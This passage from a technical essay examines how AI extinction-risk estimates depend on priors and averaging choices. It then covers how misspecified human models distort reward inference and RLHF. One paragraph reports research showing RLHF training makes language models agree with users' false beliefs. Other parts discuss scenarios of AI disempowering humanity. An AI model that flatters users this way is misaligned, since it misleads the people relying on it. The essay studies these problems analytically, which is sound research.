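| Species facing a new, much more intelligent species | 6.7% |

The choice of class alone changes the answer more than a thousandfold. The estimate in the last row can vary nearly as much, even when based on the same extinctions, depending on which animals count as "much more intelligent". About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, which suggests a risk of 50%. But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the others had caused. Dividing by eight gives 6%, and dividing instead by the 450 or so species of primate gives 0.1%.

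The row for past inventions depends heavily on its own prior, because no invention has yet killed everyone. Suppose there have been ten alarming inventions so far. The prior Freitas-Groff used, which favours values near 0 and 1, gives the next one a 4.5% chance of causing extinction, while a uniform prior gives it 8.3%.

The estimate also depends on how the classes are combined. The arithmetic mean across them is 3.75%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%. A geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root, so a single tiny value lowers it sharply. The choice of event matters too. When Freitas-Groff asked what share of humanity's resources AI would control, the answers ranged from 5% to 60%.

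Freitas-Groff concluded that most reference classes do not support a risk above 50% but do make the risk too large to dismiss. The first conclusion holds under nearly every choice above. The second depends on giving real weight to species or inventions as reference classes, because asteroids and past AI accidents alone would put the risk below 0.1%.

### The dispute over Bates's average

Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* breaks the catastrophe into six steps, all of which must happen. For example, safe systems must be harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and an AI that misbehaves must gain enough power to disempower nearly everyone. Bates asked 42 people interested in the subject for the probability of each step, given the earlier ones. Multiplying the average answers gives a risk of 18.7%.

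To account for uncertainty about each step, Bates then ran a simulation that picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six together, repeating this 5,000 times. One very low answer makes the whole product small, and no high answer can make up for it, because multiplying by even 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half of the simulated risks were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. Their geometric mean, which Bates calculated from odds, was 1.6%.

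Critics objected to the choice of mean. If each simulated risk describes a way the world might be, a person's probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean of those risks. For example, if the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 20%, the probability of catastrophe is about 10%. The geometric mean is 1.4%, or 1.6% if one takes the geometric mean of the odds, as Bates did. In Bates's own results, a 5% chance of a risk of at least 50% contributes at least 2.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, which is already more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all the simulations is just under 10%.

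Bates replied that any single average is misleading. In Bates's example, a bad electrician wired some of the houses on a street, and those have a 50% chance of fire each year, while the rest have a 1% chance. Bates is right that an owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do, and this is a good reason to report the spread. But an owner who has to buy insurance today without knowing who did the wiring still needs the arithmetic mean.

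The simulation's spread is also doubtful. Two people can both answer 50%, one because they think the outcome depends on chance, like a coin toss, and the other because they think the problem is either very easy or very hard but don't know which. Only the second believes in low-risk and high-risk worlds, but the simulation treats their answers alike. The result is also sensitive to a few respondents. When Bates dropped outlying answers at a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

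Every simulation also assumes that catastrophe needs all six steps. Critics think catastrophe could happen in several ways, and if so, the six-step product leaves out some of the risk. Bates acknowledged that the essay tested uncertainty about the numbers but not about the model's structure. The 84 priors in the ECMO trial had the same weakness.

### Whether to give a probability at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use such estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a trusted model or a good forecasting record. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no past case is similar enough to extinction from AI, and that no theory of it is as dependable as the physics used to predict asteroid impacts. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates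 for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the median among forecasters with strong records was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of debate. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the forecasts mostly reflect the priors participants started with.

A good forecasting record would not help much either. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event but never reports less than 1%. Under one standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that this person is worse than someone who reports the true probabilities. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks enormously and still have an excellent record.

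This objection is strong against relying on any one number. It is weaker against a range, because a government that ignores the estimates still has to decide whether to restrict a technology. If a policy is worthwhile at every probability in the range, nobody has to defend a particular one. But if the policy is worthwhile at only some of those probabilities, the objection stands, because the estimates then justify neither adopting the policy nor rejecting it.

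Language models agree about AI risk much more than people do, but their agreement gives no good reason to narrow the class of priors. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models for the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably included surveys of those researchers, and Kauk does not regard their answers as independent judgements.

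*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes reporting the uncertainty directly. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, those sides suggest a 1/3 chance of rolling a star. But the die could have as few as one star or as many as four, so the chance could be as low as 1/6 or as high as 4/6. Lohn calls the 1/6 the Belief in a star and the 4/6 its Plausibility. For a single body of evidence like this, they are the same as the lower and upper probabilities of a credal set.

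Lohn wants policymakers to also ask experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Whatever remains is ignorance. Two experts can give the same probability with very different amounts of ignorance. One who says 25% might have a Belief of 25% and no ignorance. Another might have a Belief of 0.1%, evidence against of 0.3% and 99.6% ignorance, which also works out at 25% under Lohn's formula.

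The difficulty is in combining experts' answers. Two experts might assign 15% and 20% to catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn acknowledges that the choice of rule can produce strange results. The proposal is useful for asking questions, but an analyst who combines the answers should also check the range of results across combining rules.

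Researchers have barely started this work. Davidson, Freitas-Groff and Bates all explored their uncertainty without using any of Berger's formal classes of priors, and Lohn had not yet seen anyone apply Belief and Plausibility to AI risk.

### Comparing the range with a threshold

Growiec and Prettner model a planner who must choose whether to let AI take over the economy's main decisions. If the AI shares human goals, consumption grows by as much as 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If it doesn't, everyone dies immediately. If W₀ is the value of the future without the takeover and W₁ is its value if the takeover goes well, the planner accepts a probability of extinction p as long as (1 − p)W₁ is at least W₀. The highest probability the planner accepts is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁.

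The threshold depends mostly on risk aversion, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. Above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and no amount of growth can make up for a substantial chance of losing everything. With growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3% a year, the thresholds compare with Freitas-Groff's range as follows:

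| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk | Range of 0.01% to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | Entirely below the threshold |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | On both sides |
| 2 | 0.001% | Entirely above the threshold |

(Growiec and Prettner's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their calculation gives 0.0028, which is 0.28%.)

The comparison is only an illustration, because Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of extinction by 2070, while the planner faces a risk of immediate extinction after a takeover. It still shows where more work on the prior would help. At a risk aversion of 1 or 2, the planner's choice is the same for every prior in the class, so two planners who disagree differ in their values. The choice depends on the prior only at 1.5, where maximality rules out neither option and the worst-case rule rejects the takeover.

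The level of risk that would change a decision differs from one decision to another. Growiec and Prettner find that paying to reduce the risk is worthwhile even when the risk is low. The same wide range of risk estimates could therefore support spending on safety without settling whether to build the technology.

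## Testing whether an inferred goal depends on the model of the human

Estimates of AI risk depend mostly on the prior, but when an AI system tries to work out what a person wants, the likelihood is usually the less reliable input. The system can't observe the person's goal directly, so it has to infer it from what the person does. This is called reward inference, where "reward" is a number for how much the person values each outcome. When the evidence is a series of actions, it is called inverse reinforcement learning. The system needs a human model, which is a rule for how a person's goals produce their behaviour. That rule supplies the likelihood, so an analyst who wants to check the inferred goal has to vary the human model as well as the prior.

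### The usual human model

Most systems assume Boltzmann rationality: a person picks an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If V(a) is the value of option a, then

P(a) = exp(βV(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(βV) over all the options

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost never make a mistake. If β is 1 and one of two options is better by 1, the person picks it 73% of the time. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule.

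The analyst has to supply the list of options, the value of β and a way of calculating V, and any of these can be wrong. Suppose a person chooses 10 now over a reward that would arrive three steps later. Their discount factor is the fraction of a reward's value that survives each step of delay. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95 and that the person makes no mistakes, the later reward keeps 0.95³, or 86%, of its value, so the analyst infers that it is worth less than about 11.7. With a discount factor of 0.8, the reward keeps only 51% of its value, and the upper limit rises to about 19.5. If the true discount factor is 0.8 and the reward is worth 15, the analyst who assumed 0.95 has ruled out the reward's true value.

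Allowing for mistakes doesn't solve the problem. With β at 1, this person takes the 10 in about 91% of repeated choices. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can match that figure exactly by concluding that the later reward is worth 9. Both models fit the record equally well, and further choices of the same kind only make the analyst more certain that the later reward is worth 9. An assistant that could deliver either reward today would deliver the 10, even though the person would prefer the 15.

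In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a similar case. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that did not account for procrastination assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A model that accounted for it never assigned this a high probability. When Alice did the work, the first model's estimate returned to roughly its starting value, because the model now treated her whole record as noise.

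Accurate predictions are also weak evidence that an inferred goal is correct. In another of their examples, someone does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. An analyst also cannot count on learning the human model from the same behaviour, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to separate a person's goals from their biases.

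### How much damage a small error can do

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the human model has to be. It measures the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each action's true probability to its assumed probability, and averages this over the actions a person really takes. The divergence is zero when the true and assumed probabilities match.

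Hong and colleagues first show that a model can predict a person's behaviour closely and still lead to a badly wrong inferred reward. If actions can vary continuously, then for any assumed model, any data set and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible human whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. If the person's reward parameter is below 0.001, they are much more likely to choose a number in a tiny interval around the one the analyst happened to observe. The interval is so narrow that overall behaviour hardly changes, but the observed choice is now strong evidence for a parameter below 0.001, and the analyst's model misses it. The brittleness results for Bayesian inference use much the same construction.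 Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave this way, which seems right, since the bias has to occur exactly where the data fall.

Their second result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. For any action, plot the logarithm of its probability against the reward parameters. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c, under both the true and the assumed model. Then:

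Expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between true and assumed behaviour

If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.05, the expected squared error is at most 0.05. Halving the divergence halves this bound, so work on better human models is useful. The divergence caused by a wrong discount factor is provably at most proportional to the error in that factor.

The bound gets weaker as c gets smaller. In the discounting example, suppose the later reward could be worth anything from 0 to 20. Someone offered 10 now will behave almost identically whether the later reward is worth 0 or 1, so the curve is nearly flat there and c is below 0.00004. With c that small, the bound allows a squared error of 500 for a divergence of 0.01. The largest possible squared error is 400, so the bound rules nothing out.

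Hong and colleagues tested how errors in the inferred reward relate to divergence between the assumed model of the human and the actual one. They used three gridworlds, in which a simulated person moves from square to square towards a goal of unknown value. The person has to avoid lava and can stop early at a waypoint worth 1, and 30% of moves go astray. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray and others were too impatient, while the assumed model had neither fault. When the assumed model diverged only slightly from the simulated person, the error in the inferred reward was also small.

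The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Here the analyst has to infer where the landing pad is. The researchers first simulated pilots who misjudged the engines or were still learning. They then recorded ten people and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The inferred position of the pad became more accurate as the researchers shifted the assumed model of the pilot from a near-perfect one towards the program trained on human play.

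These tests are encouraging but narrow. Each had a single unknown number, and in the last one the researchers moved the model straight towards the right answer, which an analyst in the field can't do. Hong and colleagues also state several limits:

- They assume that only one reward fits the data best.
- Log-concavity fails in some simple navigation problems, and anyone who relies on the bound there could get a catastrophically bad inference without knowing it.
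- They do not bound how badly an agent might act on the inferred reward in a new environment, because some environments magnify small errors.

They used maximum likelihood, which picks the single best-fitting reward, because it scales better to large problems than computing a posterior. Their results therefore describe the error of one estimate and don't give a range of posteriors.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

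*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compared three standard models of human behaviour. The model in which people choose perfectly was highly sensitive to error, while Boltzmann rationality tolerated at least moderate error. A third model, in which people seek reward while keeping their behaviour as random as possible, fell in between. None of them tolerated a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of how actions change the world.

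Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, then measured how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when the model of the human is wrong. Their distance is 0 when two rewards give the same ranking of all possible behaviors and 1 when the rankings are opposite. If the discount factor is wrong by any amount, none of the three models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

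Suppose a reward function gives 800 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. For someone with a discount factor of 0.8, the penalty is worth 800 on entry, so the two terms cancel and have no effect on behaviour. At 0.81 they leave a net loss of 10, which would be 10,000 if both terms were a thousand times larger. No amount of watching the person can reveal whether their reward contains such terms, but the terms matter as soon as the discount factor changes.

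A wrong β does no harm by this measure because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same factor, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change if the analyst has fixed one reward in advance, as in the discounting example, where one reward is fixed at 10.

Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring error by squared distance, because two reward functions with tiny values can be very close by that measure and still rank everything in opposite orders. They also object that several reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has established how often log-concavity holds.

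Those criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are consistent. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function, including ones with huge hidden rewards. In the gridworlds and Lunar Lander, only one number was unknown, so no candidate reward function included these. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidates might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward function remains a candidate. An analyst with good reason to limit the reward to a few quantities can therefore be fairly hopeful, but this reassurance doesn't extend to fitting a large neural network to the same behaviour.

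### Options the person never considered

Freedman and colleagues studied errors in a robot's assumptions about which options a person chose from. Suppose a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered a cheaper, fuller packet will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

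The researchers simulated people and robots in four gridworlds, with 24 runs for each kind of error. Regret here is the reward the robot loses by using the wrong list instead of the right one.

| Error in the robot's list | Mean regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Omits some of the person's options, but both lists contain the best one | 0.04 | – |
| Adds options, but both lists contain the best one | −0.04 | – |
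| Adds options, including one better than any the person had | 0.23 | 1.6 |
| Omits some options and adds others, including a better one | 2.06 | 24.7 |

The first two errors have opposite effects, which cancel on average if the errors are equally likely and the person would make the same choice from either list. The last error is dangerous because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, and the robot then concludes that the person wants the opposite of what they really want. This can't happen if the list contains everything the person could have done, unless they had only one option. An analyst who is unsure what to list should therefore worry more about leaving out a poor option than about adding one.

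### Preference models in language-model training

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The usual model of how people choose, Bradley–Terry, is the Boltzmann rule with two options. Recent work has found problems with nearly every part of it.

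People who give ratings may have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two data sets of human ratings. Dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This is in effect a robustness check, and it shows that the reversed verdicts depend on assuming that every rating expresses a preference. It doesn't show which verdicts are correct, because inconsistent raters may also hold different values from the other raters.

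Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of responses and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the screen presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the rejected response. This shows how weakly people hold such preferences, but it doesn't show that their original choices were mistaken.

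Wu also trained reward models on data after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing 16% of labels in a small model, or 33% in a larger one, halved the average gap in score between preferred and rejected responses. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy on the usual test by only 0.9 percentage points. With half the labels reversed, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses was no better than choosing at random, according to a reward model trained on the original labels, even though the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses grew.

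A bias that raters share is harder to remove than noise, because averaging leaves it in place. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user holds a false belief. They proved that if responses agreeing with the user earn a higher average reward than responses correcting the user, even light training makes the model agree more often. This difference in reward was common in their experiments. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents the increase.

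Raters can also disagree. Suppose 60% of users prefer response A by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, 40% prefer B by a full point, and β is 10. A wins about 53% of comparisons, so a single Bradley–Terry model gives it the higher reward, although B is better on average by 0.28. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the average user satisfaction each training method achieves with the best achievable. In the worst case, RLHF falls short by a factor of at least about β, and the factor can grow exponentially with β under the usual limit on how far training may move the model. Nash learning, which looks for a mix of responses that no other mix beats head to head, keeps the factor to about β/2. No method can guarantee a smaller factor if each user makes only one comparison.

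Another assumption is the curve that turns a difference in reward into a probability of choice. In tests reported in *Sign-SZPO* (2025), most standard methods did significantly worse when the true curve was a straight line but the methods assumed Bradley–Terry's S-shape. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) presents a method that leaves the curve unspecified.

Inferring a goal can fail even with a perfect model of the human if the system can't represent the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show this for direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has one adjustable setting, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely.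 If most comparisons are between the first and third responses, training makes the first more likely and lowers the average reward, even with unlimited, error-free data.

### A procedure for human models

The analyst begins by listing plausible models of the human. These should differ in their assumptions about what options the person had, what they knew, how patient they were and how often they made mistakes. Analysts can easily forget to vary what the person knew. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An analyst who assumes that this person knew the opening hours will conclude that they wanted a walk.

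The next step is to infer the reward under each model and compare the actions that each recommends. In the discounting example, the assistant can deliver either reward today:

| Assumed discount factor | Inferred value of the later reward | Recommended delivery | Loss if the other model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9 | The 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 15 | The later reward | 1 |

The recommendation changes at a discount factor of about 0.92, so the analyst only needs to know whether the person's discount factor is above or below that. If the analyst can't find out, applying the worst-case rule to these losses favours the later reward, which loses at most 1. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose this calculation for the set of all rewards that fit the feedback. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too large, they collect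 more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. They take the link between feedback and reward as given, but an analyst can run the same calculation across several human models.

New data should come from situations where the models make different predictions. Repeating the original choice would not help tell them apart, because both models predict that the person will take the 10 about 91% of the time. Offering both rewards today removes the delay. The first model predicts that the person will then pick the other reward 26% of the time, and the second predicts 99%. If the person picks it three times in a row, the evidence favours the second model by about 55 to 1.

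Sometimes the analyst can bring the person closer to the model instead. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare routes in a delivery game. Under one model of the human, people prefer the route that has earned more so far, and under another, they prefer the route with fewer mistakes. Showing people either figure, with about 40 people in each group, made their choices fit the corresponding model better. Training people to use either figure also worked, with ten in each group. When the researchers switched to a new game, though, training people to look for mistakes no longer had a significant effect, perhaps because the training had tired them out.

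The models on the list may still share a false assumption. One warning sign is that the person makes a choice none of the models allows. Freedman and colleagues say a robot should stop relying on its inference and fall back on a safe default when it sees a person do something it had treated as impossible.
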